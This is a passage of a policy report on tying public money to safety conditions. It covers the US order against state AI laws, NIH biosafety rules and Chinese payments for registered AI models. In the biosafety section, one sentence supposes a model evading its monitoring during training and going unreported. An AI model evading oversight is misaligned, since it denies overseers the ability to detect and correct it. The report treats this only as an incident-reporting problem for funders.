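The only state law the order mentions is Colorado's, which banned "algorithmic discrimination", broadly meaning automated decisions that treat protected groups unfairly. The order claims this ban might force models to produce false results. The Commerce list must also include laws that make developers disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution, for example by infringing free speech. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) named bias testing, impact assessments and transparency rules as likely targets.

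The order could affect frontier AI safety through its treatment of state transparency rules. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The order names none of these laws, but it would allow Commerce to list a law that required developers to publish their safety plans, if officials thought the requirement violated free speech. The order exempts child-safety laws from its proposal for Congress to override state laws, but its section on funding has no such exemption.

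### Where the December order stood in late 2026

Commerce missed its 11 March 2026 deadline for both the list and the broadband rules, and neither had appeared by 24 April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). On 30 June, NTIA head Arielle Roth promised Congress that guidance on about $20 billion of delayed funds would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

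In guidance issued on 3 September, NTIA told states to use some of the money for another round of building, aimed at homes and businesses that had missed out on the earlier bidding. It left other uses, and the exclusion of states with onerous AI laws, to a later notice (Broadband Breakfast, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). The agency still expected $21 billion to remain unspent, about half of the programme. The next day it said further guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). States were still waiting at the end of the month (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

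NTIA was therefore holding back money from all states, including those with no AI laws, and had not excluded any state by name. The delay itself therefore gave no state a reason to repeal its AI laws.

The order led to few lawsuits at first. Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on 9 January 2026, but it had brought no cases by about March, partly because it was waiting for the Commerce list, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). In August the Justice Department supported a suit by Elon Musk's xAI against Minnesota over its ban on "nudify" tools, which use AI to make fake nude images. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a federal judge was then considering whether to block the ban. The case is about whether a state may have such a law and does not test the funding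 condition.

Colorado has since repealed its law, though a federal proposal in July 2026 still singled it out (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The repeal is weak evidence that the funding threat worked. Governors had already vetoed or weakened several broad AI bills because they thought the rules were too hard on the industry, and the White House was also calling state legislators about bills it disliked.

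Other states kept regulating AI. New York's governor signed the state's frontier AI law later in the same month as the order. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that by June 2026 states were passing more, though narrower, AI laws, including rules on what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. According to Jones (2026) in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, in December the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, still described state regulation as expanding.

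The states' persistence makes sense if they doubted they would lose the money. An equal split of the $21 billion among the programme's 56 states and territories would give each $375 million, though the real shares differ widely. A state loses its share only if Commerce lists its law, NTIA applies the exclusion and the courts uphold it. If each of these had an even chance, the expected loss would be about $47 million. A legislature worried about AI risks might well accept that.

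### Constitutional limits on funding conditions

Congress can attach conditions to federal money, and states often accept rules that Congress could not easily impose on them directly. The Supreme Court set out the limits in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), when it upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that allowed alcohol sales to people under 21. The Court said a condition must serve the general welfare, be clear enough for states to know what they are accepting, and relate to the purpose of the programme. It must also not require anything the Constitution forbids or put so much pressure on states that it amounts to compulsion. The drinking age passed the test partly because one purpose of highway funding is safe travel, and young people were driving across state borders to drink.

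*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) was the first case in which the Court found a funding condition on states too coercive. The Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, to many more adults. A state that refused the expansion could have lost all its Medicaid money, including funds for people it already covered. That money made up more than a tenth of a typical state's budget, while South Dakota had risked less than half of one percent of its budget in *Dole*. The Court allowed the government to withhold only the new money.

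The broadband condition is probably not coercive, because the $21 billion is a one-time payment equal to about 0.7 percent of the roughly $3 trillion that states spend each year. The condition looks much weaker on clarity. The 2021 law does not mention state AI laws, and states applied for the programme and drew up their plans before the president introduced the exclusion. The condition also has little connection to the programme, since a law about chatbots does not make it harder to lay cable. The order addresses this objection by requiring NTIA to explain how differing state AI rules threaten broadband projects.

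An even bigger problem is that the power to attach conditions belongs to Congress, not the president. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that President Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorised the condition. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision linking broadband money to state AI laws from a bill. The government could argue that the 2021 law lets NTIA decide how states use leftover money, but that is different from deciding which states deserve it.

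The remaining case, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), or *AID v. AOSI*, concerns speech. A 2003 law funded organisations that fought HIV/AIDS abroad, but only if they had a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some organisations feared this would make it harder to work with the people they were trying to help. The Supreme Court struck the requirement down, holding that the government can decide what its money pays for but cannot use the money to control what a recipient says outside the programme.

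### What the limits mean for an AI company

The rule against coercion protects states, which have their own powers of government under the Constitution. A company has no such powers and can normally turn down a grant, so a developer would be unlikely to defeat a safety condition by calling it coercive. The requirements of clarity and authority matter more. A court would be more willing to enforce "give evaluators access 30 days before release" than "develop AI responsibly", and an agency would need to show that Congress had authorised the condition.

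| Condition on a subsidised developer | Likely to survive a constitutional challenge? |
|---|---|
| Let the government test models trained with the subsidised computing | Yes |
| Report serious incidents involving those models to the funder | Yes |
| Test every model the company releases, including those built without public money | Probably, if Congress clearly authorised it |
| Publish the results of safety tests | Probably, if the results are factual and concern the funded work |
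| Adopt a policy stating that advanced AI threatens humanity | No |
| Stop criticising the government's AI policy | No |

A requirement to test all of a company's models applies beyond the funded project, as the CHIPS Act's limits on foreign expansion do, but it mainly regulates conduct. The fifth condition closely resembles the one in *AID v. AOSI* because it requires the company to adopt the government's opinion as its own.

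Conditions on what a model may say are harder to judge. A rule that a subsidised model must refuse to help with weapons could count as a product safety requirement or as a restriction on speech, and it is unsettled how far the Constitution protects the output of AI models. A funder could reduce the legal risk by applying the rule only to models trained with public money.

The December order's argument could also make federal safety conditions harder to defend. If courts agree that laws requiring developers to disclose safety information violate free speech, companies will use the same reasoning against a funder that asks them to publish test results. The funder would still have a better defence than a state, because companies can turn down the money.

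Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is giving up all of its BEAD grants, according to *Starlink Giving Up All BEAD Money* (Hearn, 2026). It objected to contract terms on financial reporting and cost allocation that differed between states. It will keep its assigned locations without the grants in states that adopt NTIA's standard contract, and leave the programme in the others. Starlink objected to ordinary accounting rules, and a well-funded AI developer could likewise turn down public money if it had to give evaluators access to its models.

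### How long a condition lasts

| Legal form | Who can remove the condition | Example | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president, at once | Evaluations at federal data-centre sites | About six months |
| Agency funding rules | The agency, by issuing a new notice | Labour and climate rules for BEAD | About three years |
| Signed contract | The government and the company together | Milestones in Intel's CHIPS award | Nine months |
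| Statute | Congress | Digital Equity Act of 2021 | Still in force in September 2026 |

Executive orders are the weakest way to set safety conditions. President Trump revoked Biden's wider October 2023 order on safe AI less than 15 months after it was issued, according to Counsel Stack, an online edition of US law. An order has the most effect when agencies quickly turn it into regulations or contracts, but most of the deadlines in the January 2025 order fell after Biden had left office.

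Agency rules last somewhat longer, but an agency can rewrite them while a programme is under way. In June 2025 NTIA dropped its climate planning requirement for broadband projects and cut the labour rules to a promise to obey existing law, according to NTIA's *BEAD SBLN RPN Training Slide Deck* (2025). The 2021 law still requires projects to follow best practices for reliable and resilient networks, but it leaves NTIA to define those practices, so the agency could ask for much less.

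The same notice made states cancel every provisional award and rerun their competitions within 90 days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NTIA Overhauls BEAD Broadband Subsidy Program* (2025). A company that had won money in the first round, and perhaps planned to meet the labour rules, had no contract to rely on. An AI developer with only a provisional award would be sensible to put off expensive safety work until it had a signed agreement.

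A contract protects the company better than it protects the public. If a developer had signed a lease under Biden's order, revoking the order would not have changed the lease, and the next administration could not have added new duties without the developer's consent. But it could have offered to remove the evaluation term, and the developer would have had good reason to agree. Intel's award changed in a similar way. The public takes no part in these negotiations, so a safety condition lasts only while at least one party to the contract wants to keep it.

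A statute is the most durable form because a president cannot repeal it. President Trump tried to end the $2.75 billion Digital Equity Act, which funds training and equipment to help people get online, and a federal judge ruled that he could not do so alone. The judge also held that using race as a factor in awarding the grants was unconstitutional, and the split decision has left some digital-skills programmes halted, according to *Rural Americans Wait After Judge Delivers Mixed Ruling on Digital Equity Dollars* (Tribble, 2026). A statute can therefore remain law while the money it promises goes unpaid, and a safety condition that depends on continuing payments would then lose its force.

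To make a condition durable, Congress would therefore write the main duty, such as an independent evaluation before each release, into statute in precise terms, and the funder would repeat it in the contract with a clawback. The statute could also let someone outside the deal, such as an inspector general, demand enforcement. A bipartisan draft House bill would put safety duties into statute without any subsidy. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

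The December order is as easy to revoke as the January one, but its effects could last longer if states sign the agreements it proposes. A state that promised not to enforce its AI law during a grant would still be bound after the order was revoked, unless the next administration released the state from its promise.

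## Biosafety rules for US-funded laboratories

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, issued safety rules for genetic engineering in publicly funded laboratories and made them a condition of its grants. The rules have lasted fifty years and are the longest test so far of whether public money can make research safer. Biden's evaluation term for federal data-centre sites lasted about six months.

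### Where the NIH Guidelines came from

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape and infect people. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off the riskiest experiments. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to agree on precautions, and NIH developed these into its Guidelines.

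The first version of the rules banned some experiments. NIH relaxed it over the next few years as evidence grew that most of the work was less dangerous than scientists had feared. It has amended the rules 28 times since June 1994. Congress debated bills in the late 1970s that would have bound private laboratories too, but passed none of them, so grants remained the main means of enforcement.

The current NIH Guidelines (2024) apply to any institution that receives NIH support for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and similar molecules. The institution must follow them in all such research it conducts or sponsors, whoever pays. If a university has a $300,000 NIH grant for this kind of research, for example, a $5 million project of the same kind funded by a drug company must also comply. The university therefore cannot avoid the rules by moving its riskier work onto a private budget,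 as it could if the condition covered only the NIH-funded project.

### One experiment, from approval to sanction

Suppose a university team wants to add a gene that makes tuberculosis bacteria glow, so that a microscope can show whether a new drug kills them. A drug company is paying, but the university has NIH grants for other recombinant research.

The lead researcher starts with the bacterium's risk group. Group 1 agents do not cause disease in healthy adults, while Group 4 agents are likely to cause serious or lethal disease that doctors usually cannot prevent or treat. The tuberculosis bacterium is in Group 3, for agents that cause serious diseases that may be treatable. The researcher then considers how the new gene might change the bacterium. A gene that makes it glow should not make it more dangerous, but a gene for resistance to an important drug might, and the experiment could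 then need the NIH director's approval.

The university's institutional biosafety committee must approve the risk assessment and the containment level before work begins. The committee has at least five members, at least two of whom have no other connection with the university. For this experiment it would probably choose the third of four levels, at which air flows into the laboratory rather than out and staff handle open cultures in ventilated cabinets. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) advises teams to register their work if they are unsure whether it needs approval. The grant terms in NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* also require committees to publish the minutes of meetings held since June 2025.

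At this containment level, if a worker drops a flask outside the cabinet and may have breathed in bacteria, the university must tell NIH immediately, even if nobody is known to be infected. It has 30 days to report other significant problems, according to a comparison of current and proposed rules by NIH (2026).

The accident alone does not break the rules. But if the university concealed it, or the team had started work without approval, NIH could suspend, limit or end its funding for recombinant research across the university. NIH could not stop the drug company's payments, but it could require the university to get its permission before starting any recombinant project.

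The threat to withdraw funding is effective only if NIH is willing to carry it out. Suppose a university receives $40 million a year for recombinant research and would save $200,000 by skipping biosafety committee review. If NIH always withdrew a year's funding when it detected a violation, the penalty would deter the university as long as the chance of detection exceeded 0.5 percent. If NIH imposed that penalty in only one detected case in a hundred, the chance of detection would have to exceed 50 percent. Requiring prior permission is a more believable threat because it slows research without closing laboratories that did nothing wrong.

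### What the record shows

NIH does not appear to publish yearly totals of incidents or sanctions. Most of what is known comes from individual cases, many of which journalists or campaigners uncovered.

In an early case that led to sanctions, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave recombinant DNA to two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval. He lost some of his federal grants and gave up his post as head of a division. Cases like this, in which one researcher has plainly broken the rules, are the easiest for a funder to punish.

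Reporting has been much less reliable. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. As a condition of federal money, the Guidelines had for years required gene-therapy researchers to tell NIH promptly about serious medical problems in their patients. After Gelsinger's death, NIH asked for the records of trials that used the same type of virus and received 691 reports, of which researchers had submitted only 39 (about 6 percent) on time. Many of the problems may have come from the patients' illnesses rather than the treatment, but the rule made no exception for those.

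Later cases show better but still inconsistent reporting. ProPublica found that the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill reported 28 incidents with genetically engineered organisms to NIH between January 2015 and June 2020, including six that involved laboratory-made coronaviruses. Such a count may reflect honest reporting as much as carelessness. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, an air hose came loose from a worker's protective hood in December 2019 during an experiment with altered bird flu. The university took about two months to inform NIH.

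Local committees have been another weak point. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small campaign group, asked hundreds of them for their minutes and found that many could not supply useful ones and some rarely or never met. The survey is old, and the group opposed much of the research it investigated. But biosafety professionals have also asked for stronger committees. One of their associations, ABSA International (2026), urged NIH to give biosafety oversight clear authority, standards and funding, comparable to what other research committees receive.

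The toughest penalty on an institution involved a special condition in one grant. NIH had funded the EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. EcoHealth had to stop the experiments and notify NIH if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH later concluded that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. In 2023 the health department's inspector general found that NIH had monitored the grants poorly and that EcoHealth had submitted one progress report almost two years late. In January 2025 the department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

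The EcoHealth condition set a precise threshold that a laboratory could measure against, but NIH relied on the recipient to report the result, and the funding ban came more than six years after the experiments. The government also acted under intense political pressure because of the Covid-19 pandemic, so the case is weak evidence of how it would treat an ordinary breach.

No university appears to have lost all its NIH funding for recombinant research under the Guidelines. One of the heaviest penalties on a university came under the federal select agent regulations, which apply to anyone who holds certain especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. In 2008 Texas A&M University agreed to pay $1 million after breaking these regulations by failing to report a laboratory infection and other exposures. The Sunshine Project had found the infection through public-records requests.

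### Laboratories that take no federal money

A private company with no NIH funding does not have to follow the Guidelines. The table compares such a company with a university that receives NIH money for recombinant research.

| Work | NIH Guidelines | July 2026 policy on dangerous pathogen research | Select agent regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded project at the university | Binding | Binding | Binding |
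| Privately funded project at the university | Binding | University must assess and report it, but the ban does not apply | Binding |
| Project at a company with no federal money | Voluntary | Encouraged | Binding |

Companies can comply with the Guidelines voluntarily, and those that do can register a committee and protect their trade secrets. Some have good reasons to comply, such as a university partner that requires it. Nobody seems to have published how many companies comply voluntarily or checked how well they do it. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) asked for ideas on encouraging voluntary compliance at institutions the agency does not fund.

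In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH rules binding on all recombinant DNA work in the city, whoever paid for it. The rule did not drive companies away, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of the biotechnology industry. Scientists had already written the standard as a condition on grants, so the city only had to turn it into law. Safety conditions on AI funding could likewise provide the standards for wider regulation.

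### Rules for the riskiest pathogens

The Guidelines mainly cover whether a laboratory can contain an experiment safely, while separate policies cover whether the government should fund it. In 2011 two teams with NIH funding showed that altered bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets. A government advisory board first recommended publishing the papers with some details removed, then had to reconsider whether to publish them in full. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes that decision as the start of a new era of debate over experiments that make pathogens deadlier or easier to spread.

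In 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the government paused new funding for studies that would give new functions to influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, according to The Scientist's *dual-use research*. NIH lifted the pause in 2017, when the health department set up a panel to review proposals likely to create more dangerous pandemic pathogens. GAO found in 2023 that the department had not made clear which proposals needed review.

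The panel also had a narrower reach than the NIH Guidelines, because it covered only research the department was considering funding. In 2022 Boston University scientists combined parts of two Covid strains. The university said it had paid for the work itself and its biosafety committee had approved it. *COVID research transparency* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2022) reports that NIH rebuked the university for not asking permission, although the new virus killed fewer mice than the original strain. It is hard to justify a sanction when scientists and the funder disagree about whether a rule applied.

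A policy published in May 2024 put research that others could easily misuse and research that could make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic under a single system. Researchers had to identify such projects, and their institutions had to agree with the funder on a plan to reduce the risks. For the second, riskier category, NIH planned to require reports every six months, according to COGR, an association of research universities. Scientists who broke the rules could lose federal funding, and their institutions could lose it for all life-science research, The Dispatch reported. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for stricter rules, gave the policy an A minus but wanted the public to get more information about risky projects, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024) in The New York Times.

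The policy never took effect. Institutions had prepared for it to start on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

### The May 2025 order and the July 2026 ban

The White House's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight. It suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous and told agencies to add new terms to their grants. An institution that broke the order could lose its funding at once and be ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years, and the government could treat a researcher's violation as the employer's, according to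 the law firm Akin's *Trump Executive Order Tracker* (2025).

The U.S. government issued the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July, more than ten months late. The policy bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new species. The ban also covers recreating extinct pathogens and making "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. If a project only might produce one of these results, a new independent body must review it before an agency can fund it.

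Researchers must state in writing whether their project falls into either category. The review body may check up to 25 percent of the statements from researchers who say their project falls into neither. Anyone whose project unexpectedly becomes banned research must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours.

The policy also requires grant recipients to accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This wording refers to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who obtained money by making false statements. A false statement behind a $2 million grant could therefore cost up to $6 million plus penalties. Employees, including laboratory technicians, can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. Such lawsuits are a much better way to detect violations than relying on institutions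 to report themselves.

The five-year ban is so severe that officials may hesitate to use it. A university that receives $200 million a year in federal life-science money would lose up to $1 billion and have to close laboratories that had no part in the violation. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, NIH can end a grant awarded since 1 October 2025 if it no longer serves the agency's priorities. This weakens the threat of a ban because, as with the cancelled CHIPS research awards, a recipient that may lose the money anyway has less reason to pay for compliance.

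Scientists' main complaint is that the policy is vague. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch thought its effects could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, cites the immunologist Gigi Gronvall's view that the policy is meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. It also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remained on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the suspended work was on antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen. These cases support the critics, since a rule against creating pandemics should not have to stop ordinary tuberculosis research for more than a year.

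One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance, until 17 November 2026, while another gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027. Harvard Medical School's late-November list of regulatory changes still showed the suspended research as paused.

### New rules for ordinary laboratories

In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the Guidelines. The draft would cover natural disease-causing agents and toxins as well as genetically modified organisms. An institution with any NIH funding would have to apply it to all its research on them. Committees could let one or a few members approve some low-risk work.

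Under its draft rules, NIH would have to approve each institution's biosafety arrangements, and approval would last up to four years. Institutions would have to give notice of the most serious incidents within 24 hours and file a full report within 30 days, according to CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance. They would post final incident reports online along with any response from NIH. In its *Draft Incident Reporting Template* (2026), NIH asks for plain language so that the public can understand the reports. A new national centre would collect confidential reports of near misses, and NIH would not punish institutions for what they reported voluntarily unless someone had become infected or something had escaped. Public comment closed on 19 October, and NIH had not adopted the draft by late November.

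NIH has adopted a rule that, from 13 July 2027, requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. The policy aims to stop people ordering the genetic material of dangerous pathogens. From 11 October 2027, the rule also covers machines that make DNA in the laboratory. It affects private suppliers without federal grants too, because they will lose federally funded customers if they do not screen.

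### What carries over to AI

The federal government pays for a little over half of the research at American universities, and most universities could not replace that money. Frontier developers can raise tens of billions of dollars privately, which makes them more like the companies that the Guidelines do not bind. The DNA screening rule is therefore a better model for them. Agencies could require grant recipients to use only AI models whose developers allow independent testing. The pressure on a developer would depend on how much of its income came from grant recipients. Research laboratories are probably far more important customers for DNA suppliers than for the leading AI companies.

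Biosafety also has an agreed standard. A committee that reviews tuberculosis research can look up the bacterium's risk group and what a level 3 laboratory must contain. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, but the company writes its own levels and can change them, as it did when it narrowed the conditions for delaying a dangerous model. A funder could instead publish one list of dangerous AI abilities and the protections each requires.

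That list would not solve the problem of predicting what a new model will be able to do. In this respect AI is more like the research covered by the July 2026 policy than the work the Guidelines were written for, because officials must judge an experiment before anyone has seen its results. Vague wording in that policy caused trouble within weeks. A condition on AI funding should therefore set duties that depend on what tests find, as the EcoHealth grant did with its tenfold limit, and require someone other than the developer to run the tests.

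Biosafety committees and officers give the funder trained people inside each laboratory, and AI companies mostly lack such people. But experience under the Guidelines suggests that relying on committees and officers alone is risky. A committee of an AI developer's employees, even with two outside members, would face much more commercial pressure than a university committee. There are still few outside AI auditors.

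Hidden incidents are the biggest weakness in the biosafety record, even though colleagues may notice a spilled flask or an infected worker. Outsiders are less likely to learn that someone copied a model's weights or that a model evaded its monitoring during training. AI funders could sensibly adopt the combination in NIH's draft: quick notice of serious incidents, public reports, and no punishment for near misses that a developer reports voluntarily. The False Claims Act wording would also give staff a reason to report incidents when the company does not.

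## Chinese local payments for registered AI models

Several Chinese cities and districts pay a company after the national government has assessed and registered its AI model. NIH, by contrast, can withhold grants from universities that ignore its safety rules. The Chinese payments may be the closest existing link between public money and an assessment of an AI model. But the law already requires the assessment for services offered to the public, and much of it concerns what a chatbot may say.

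### Who must register

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023). The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use, according to another Han Kun briefing. A developer can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without this assessment.

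Guangzhou's official guide to filing describes two procedures. A company that launches its own model must file it, which requires a full security assessment. A company whose service runs on someone else's filed model only has to register the service, without submitting an assessment report. Most of the local payments are for filing rather than registration.

To file a model, the company tests it and writes a report. It sends the report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, along with its blocked keywords, test questions, and test accounts with and without the content filter. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model. If the model passes, the national regulator repeats the review and issues a filing number. A company whose model fails can change it and apply again. None of the American or European programmes had officials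 test a model before paying.

By 28 February 2026, companies had filed 796 services and registered another 481 applications, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026).

### What the assessment tests

The details are in a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, translated it in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. It is formally only recommended, but its drafters meant it to support filing, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get a filing number.

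The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 for people to check and at least 1,000 for software to check. In each sample, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all the listed risks.

In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of 300 or more dangerous or illegal questions, and no more than 5 percent of a similar sample that it should answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

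A company may not use a source of training data if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". Testers also check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and 96 percent of them must be acceptable. Automated checks cover at least a tenth of the data, and 98 percent of what they check must be acceptable.

These pass marks are averages, so a model could do very badly on one risk and still pass. If a bank of 2,000 questions had the minimum of 50 on terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 terrorism questions. A model that failed all 25 would lose only 2.5 percentage points. The refusal test has the same weakness, because 20 terrorism questions in a bank of 500 would make up about 4 percent of a sample, within the 5 percent allowance. A funder worried about a few catastrophic abilities would need a separate pass mark for each.

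### Political content and severe risks

The standard sets a minimum number of questions for each risk.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited content, such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets | 5 | 100 |
| Harm to other people's rights, health or privacy | 7 | 140 |
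| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services | 2 | 40 |

CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) says that standards of this kind reflect leaders' concern about output the Communist Party finds objectionable. The standard's text supports this reading. Its first group of risks is content that violates "socialist core values", which includes harming the national image. Companies must block at least 200 keywords for each risk in that group, twice as many as for each kind of discrimination, and update the list every week. Whether a service must be filed also depends on its influence over public opinion, regardless of the model's other abilities.

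The test looks less political by question count. The first group accounts for 35 percent of the 1,130 questions the standard allocates, and its three most clearly political risks (subversion, separatism, and harm to national security or the national image) account for 13 percent. But companies choose the subjects of the other 870 questions in a minimum-sized bank, so the political share could be much higher in practice.

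There is less evidence that the assessment covers severe risks. Besides the questions on terrorism and violence, companies must regularly check for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), monitor attempts to attack the model, and provide stronger protection for services used in critical infrastructure. These security measures are useful, but none of the 31 risks specifically concerns biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. Companies could include a question about making a weapon under terrorism or other illegal content, but the list doesn't require them to.

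The assessment is therefore mostly a test of content, and passing it is weak evidence about whether a model could cause a catastrophe. CSET also doubts that companies will follow the stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### What cities and districts pay

At least three local governments have issued rules for paying companies that file a model: the city of Chongqing, Shenzhen's Longgang district and Guangzhou's Haizhu district. The Chinese technology news site Laoyaoba reprinted Haizhu's rules. Hangzhou and Beijing's sub-centre, in the east of the city, proposed similar payments in drafts for public comment.

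| Place | Status | Payment for filing | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longgang | In force since 10 January 2025, for three years | Up to 500,000 yuan per model | 2 million yuan per company a year |
| Chongqing | Issued on 25 December 2025, runs to the end of 2027 | 500,000 yuan | First filing only |
| Haizhu | Issued in June, year unclear | Up to 1 million yuan | First filing only |
| Beijing sub-centre | Draft, October 2025 | Up to 1 million yuan, if the product is also in effective use | 1 million yuan per company a year |
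| Hangzhou | Draft, April 2025 | Up to 500,000 yuan, based on testing and related costs | One payment |

The payments are therefore tied to the assessment, although 500,000 yuan is only about $70,000. They meet the definition of a subsidy with a safety condition, at least for the parts of the assessment that reduce risk. Not every city offers them, and Xiamen's AI support package of February 2026 contains no payment for filing. Hangzhou may have changed its payment by the time it issued its final plan, which China Daily's *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* (2025) dates to 4 June 2025.

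Hangzhou's draft also offered a much larger sum, up to 50 million yuan towards the cost of training a general-purpose model. To qualify, the developer had to file the model and show through third-party tests that its performance had reached a leading international level. Once its model was safe enough to file, a company that wanted this money would have a strong incentive to use any extra computing power to improve performance.

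### Computing vouchers

Many local governments also issue computing vouchers, which refund part of what a company spends on renting chips. Shanghai's measures of July 2025 set aside 600 million yuan for vouchers that generally cover up to 30 percent of the rent. Applicants in 2026 must operate in the city and rent from an unaffiliated supplier, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2026). In Guangzhou, Baiyun district's vouchers are for companies that spend more than 1 million yuan a year on computing (Baiyun District Government, *Baiyun unveils new policy to support AI industry*, 2026).

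Most of the vouchers have no safety condition. Longgang pays up to 30 percent of a company's computing bill, to a maximum of 6 million yuan, whether or not the company has filed a model. That maximum is twelve times what the district pays a company for filing one. Wenzhou's August 2025 rules set rates according to where the technology comes from, generally covering up to 30 percent of the cost of Chinese-controlled computing and 10 percent of the cost of other computing.

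Zhuhai's draft measures of March 2025 came closest to linking vouchers to an assessment. They would have covered up to 50 percent of computing costs, or 60 percent for companies that had filed a generative AI service or a "deep synthesis" algorithm (the Chinese legal term for technology such as deepfakes), with an annual limit of 10 million yuan per company. The higher rate would have been worth at most about 1.7 million yuan a year, to a company spending about 16.7 million. A company spending 20 million would have gained nothing by filing, because it would have reached the limit at either rate. The higher rate may have been dropped, because Macau Daily Times' *Zhuhai launches $68.9M in vouchers for AI, robotics* describes the final scheme as covering up to 50 percent.

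### Whether the payment covers the cost

Hangzhou's draft seems to be the only official evidence of what filing costs. Its limit of 500,000 yuan suggests that city officials expected testing and related expenses to total about that much.

A rough estimate for a text-only model in one language is lower. Writing the minimum of 3,000 questions for the three banks might take 500 hours, at ten minutes per question. Checking 1,600 answers and 4,000 pieces of training data, at three minutes each, would take another 280 hours. At 150 yuan an hour, the work would cost about 117,000 yuan. This excludes software, consultants, regular updates and any retraining after a failed test, so the true cost could easily be several times higher.

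The payment therefore probably covers most of the testing and paperwork for a simple model, but it would not cover a long delay or major changes to a model that had failed. For a large developer, the amount would be negligible.

### What the money adds

A company that offers its own model to the Chinese public has to file it whether or not it receives a subsidy. The law also has some effect without subsidies. According to Han Kun, a leading app-store operator removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services on 31 July 2023, shortly before the Interim Measures took effect, and cited China's licensing rules.

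The money could still change some decisions. A small company might file its own model instead of building on a larger company's, or enter the public market instead of selling only to businesses. It might also file sooner or prepare more carefully. But if nine out of ten recipients would have filed anyway, a city paying 500,000 yuan each would spend 5 million yuan for each additional assessment. Nobody appears to have measured how many would have filed without the payment.

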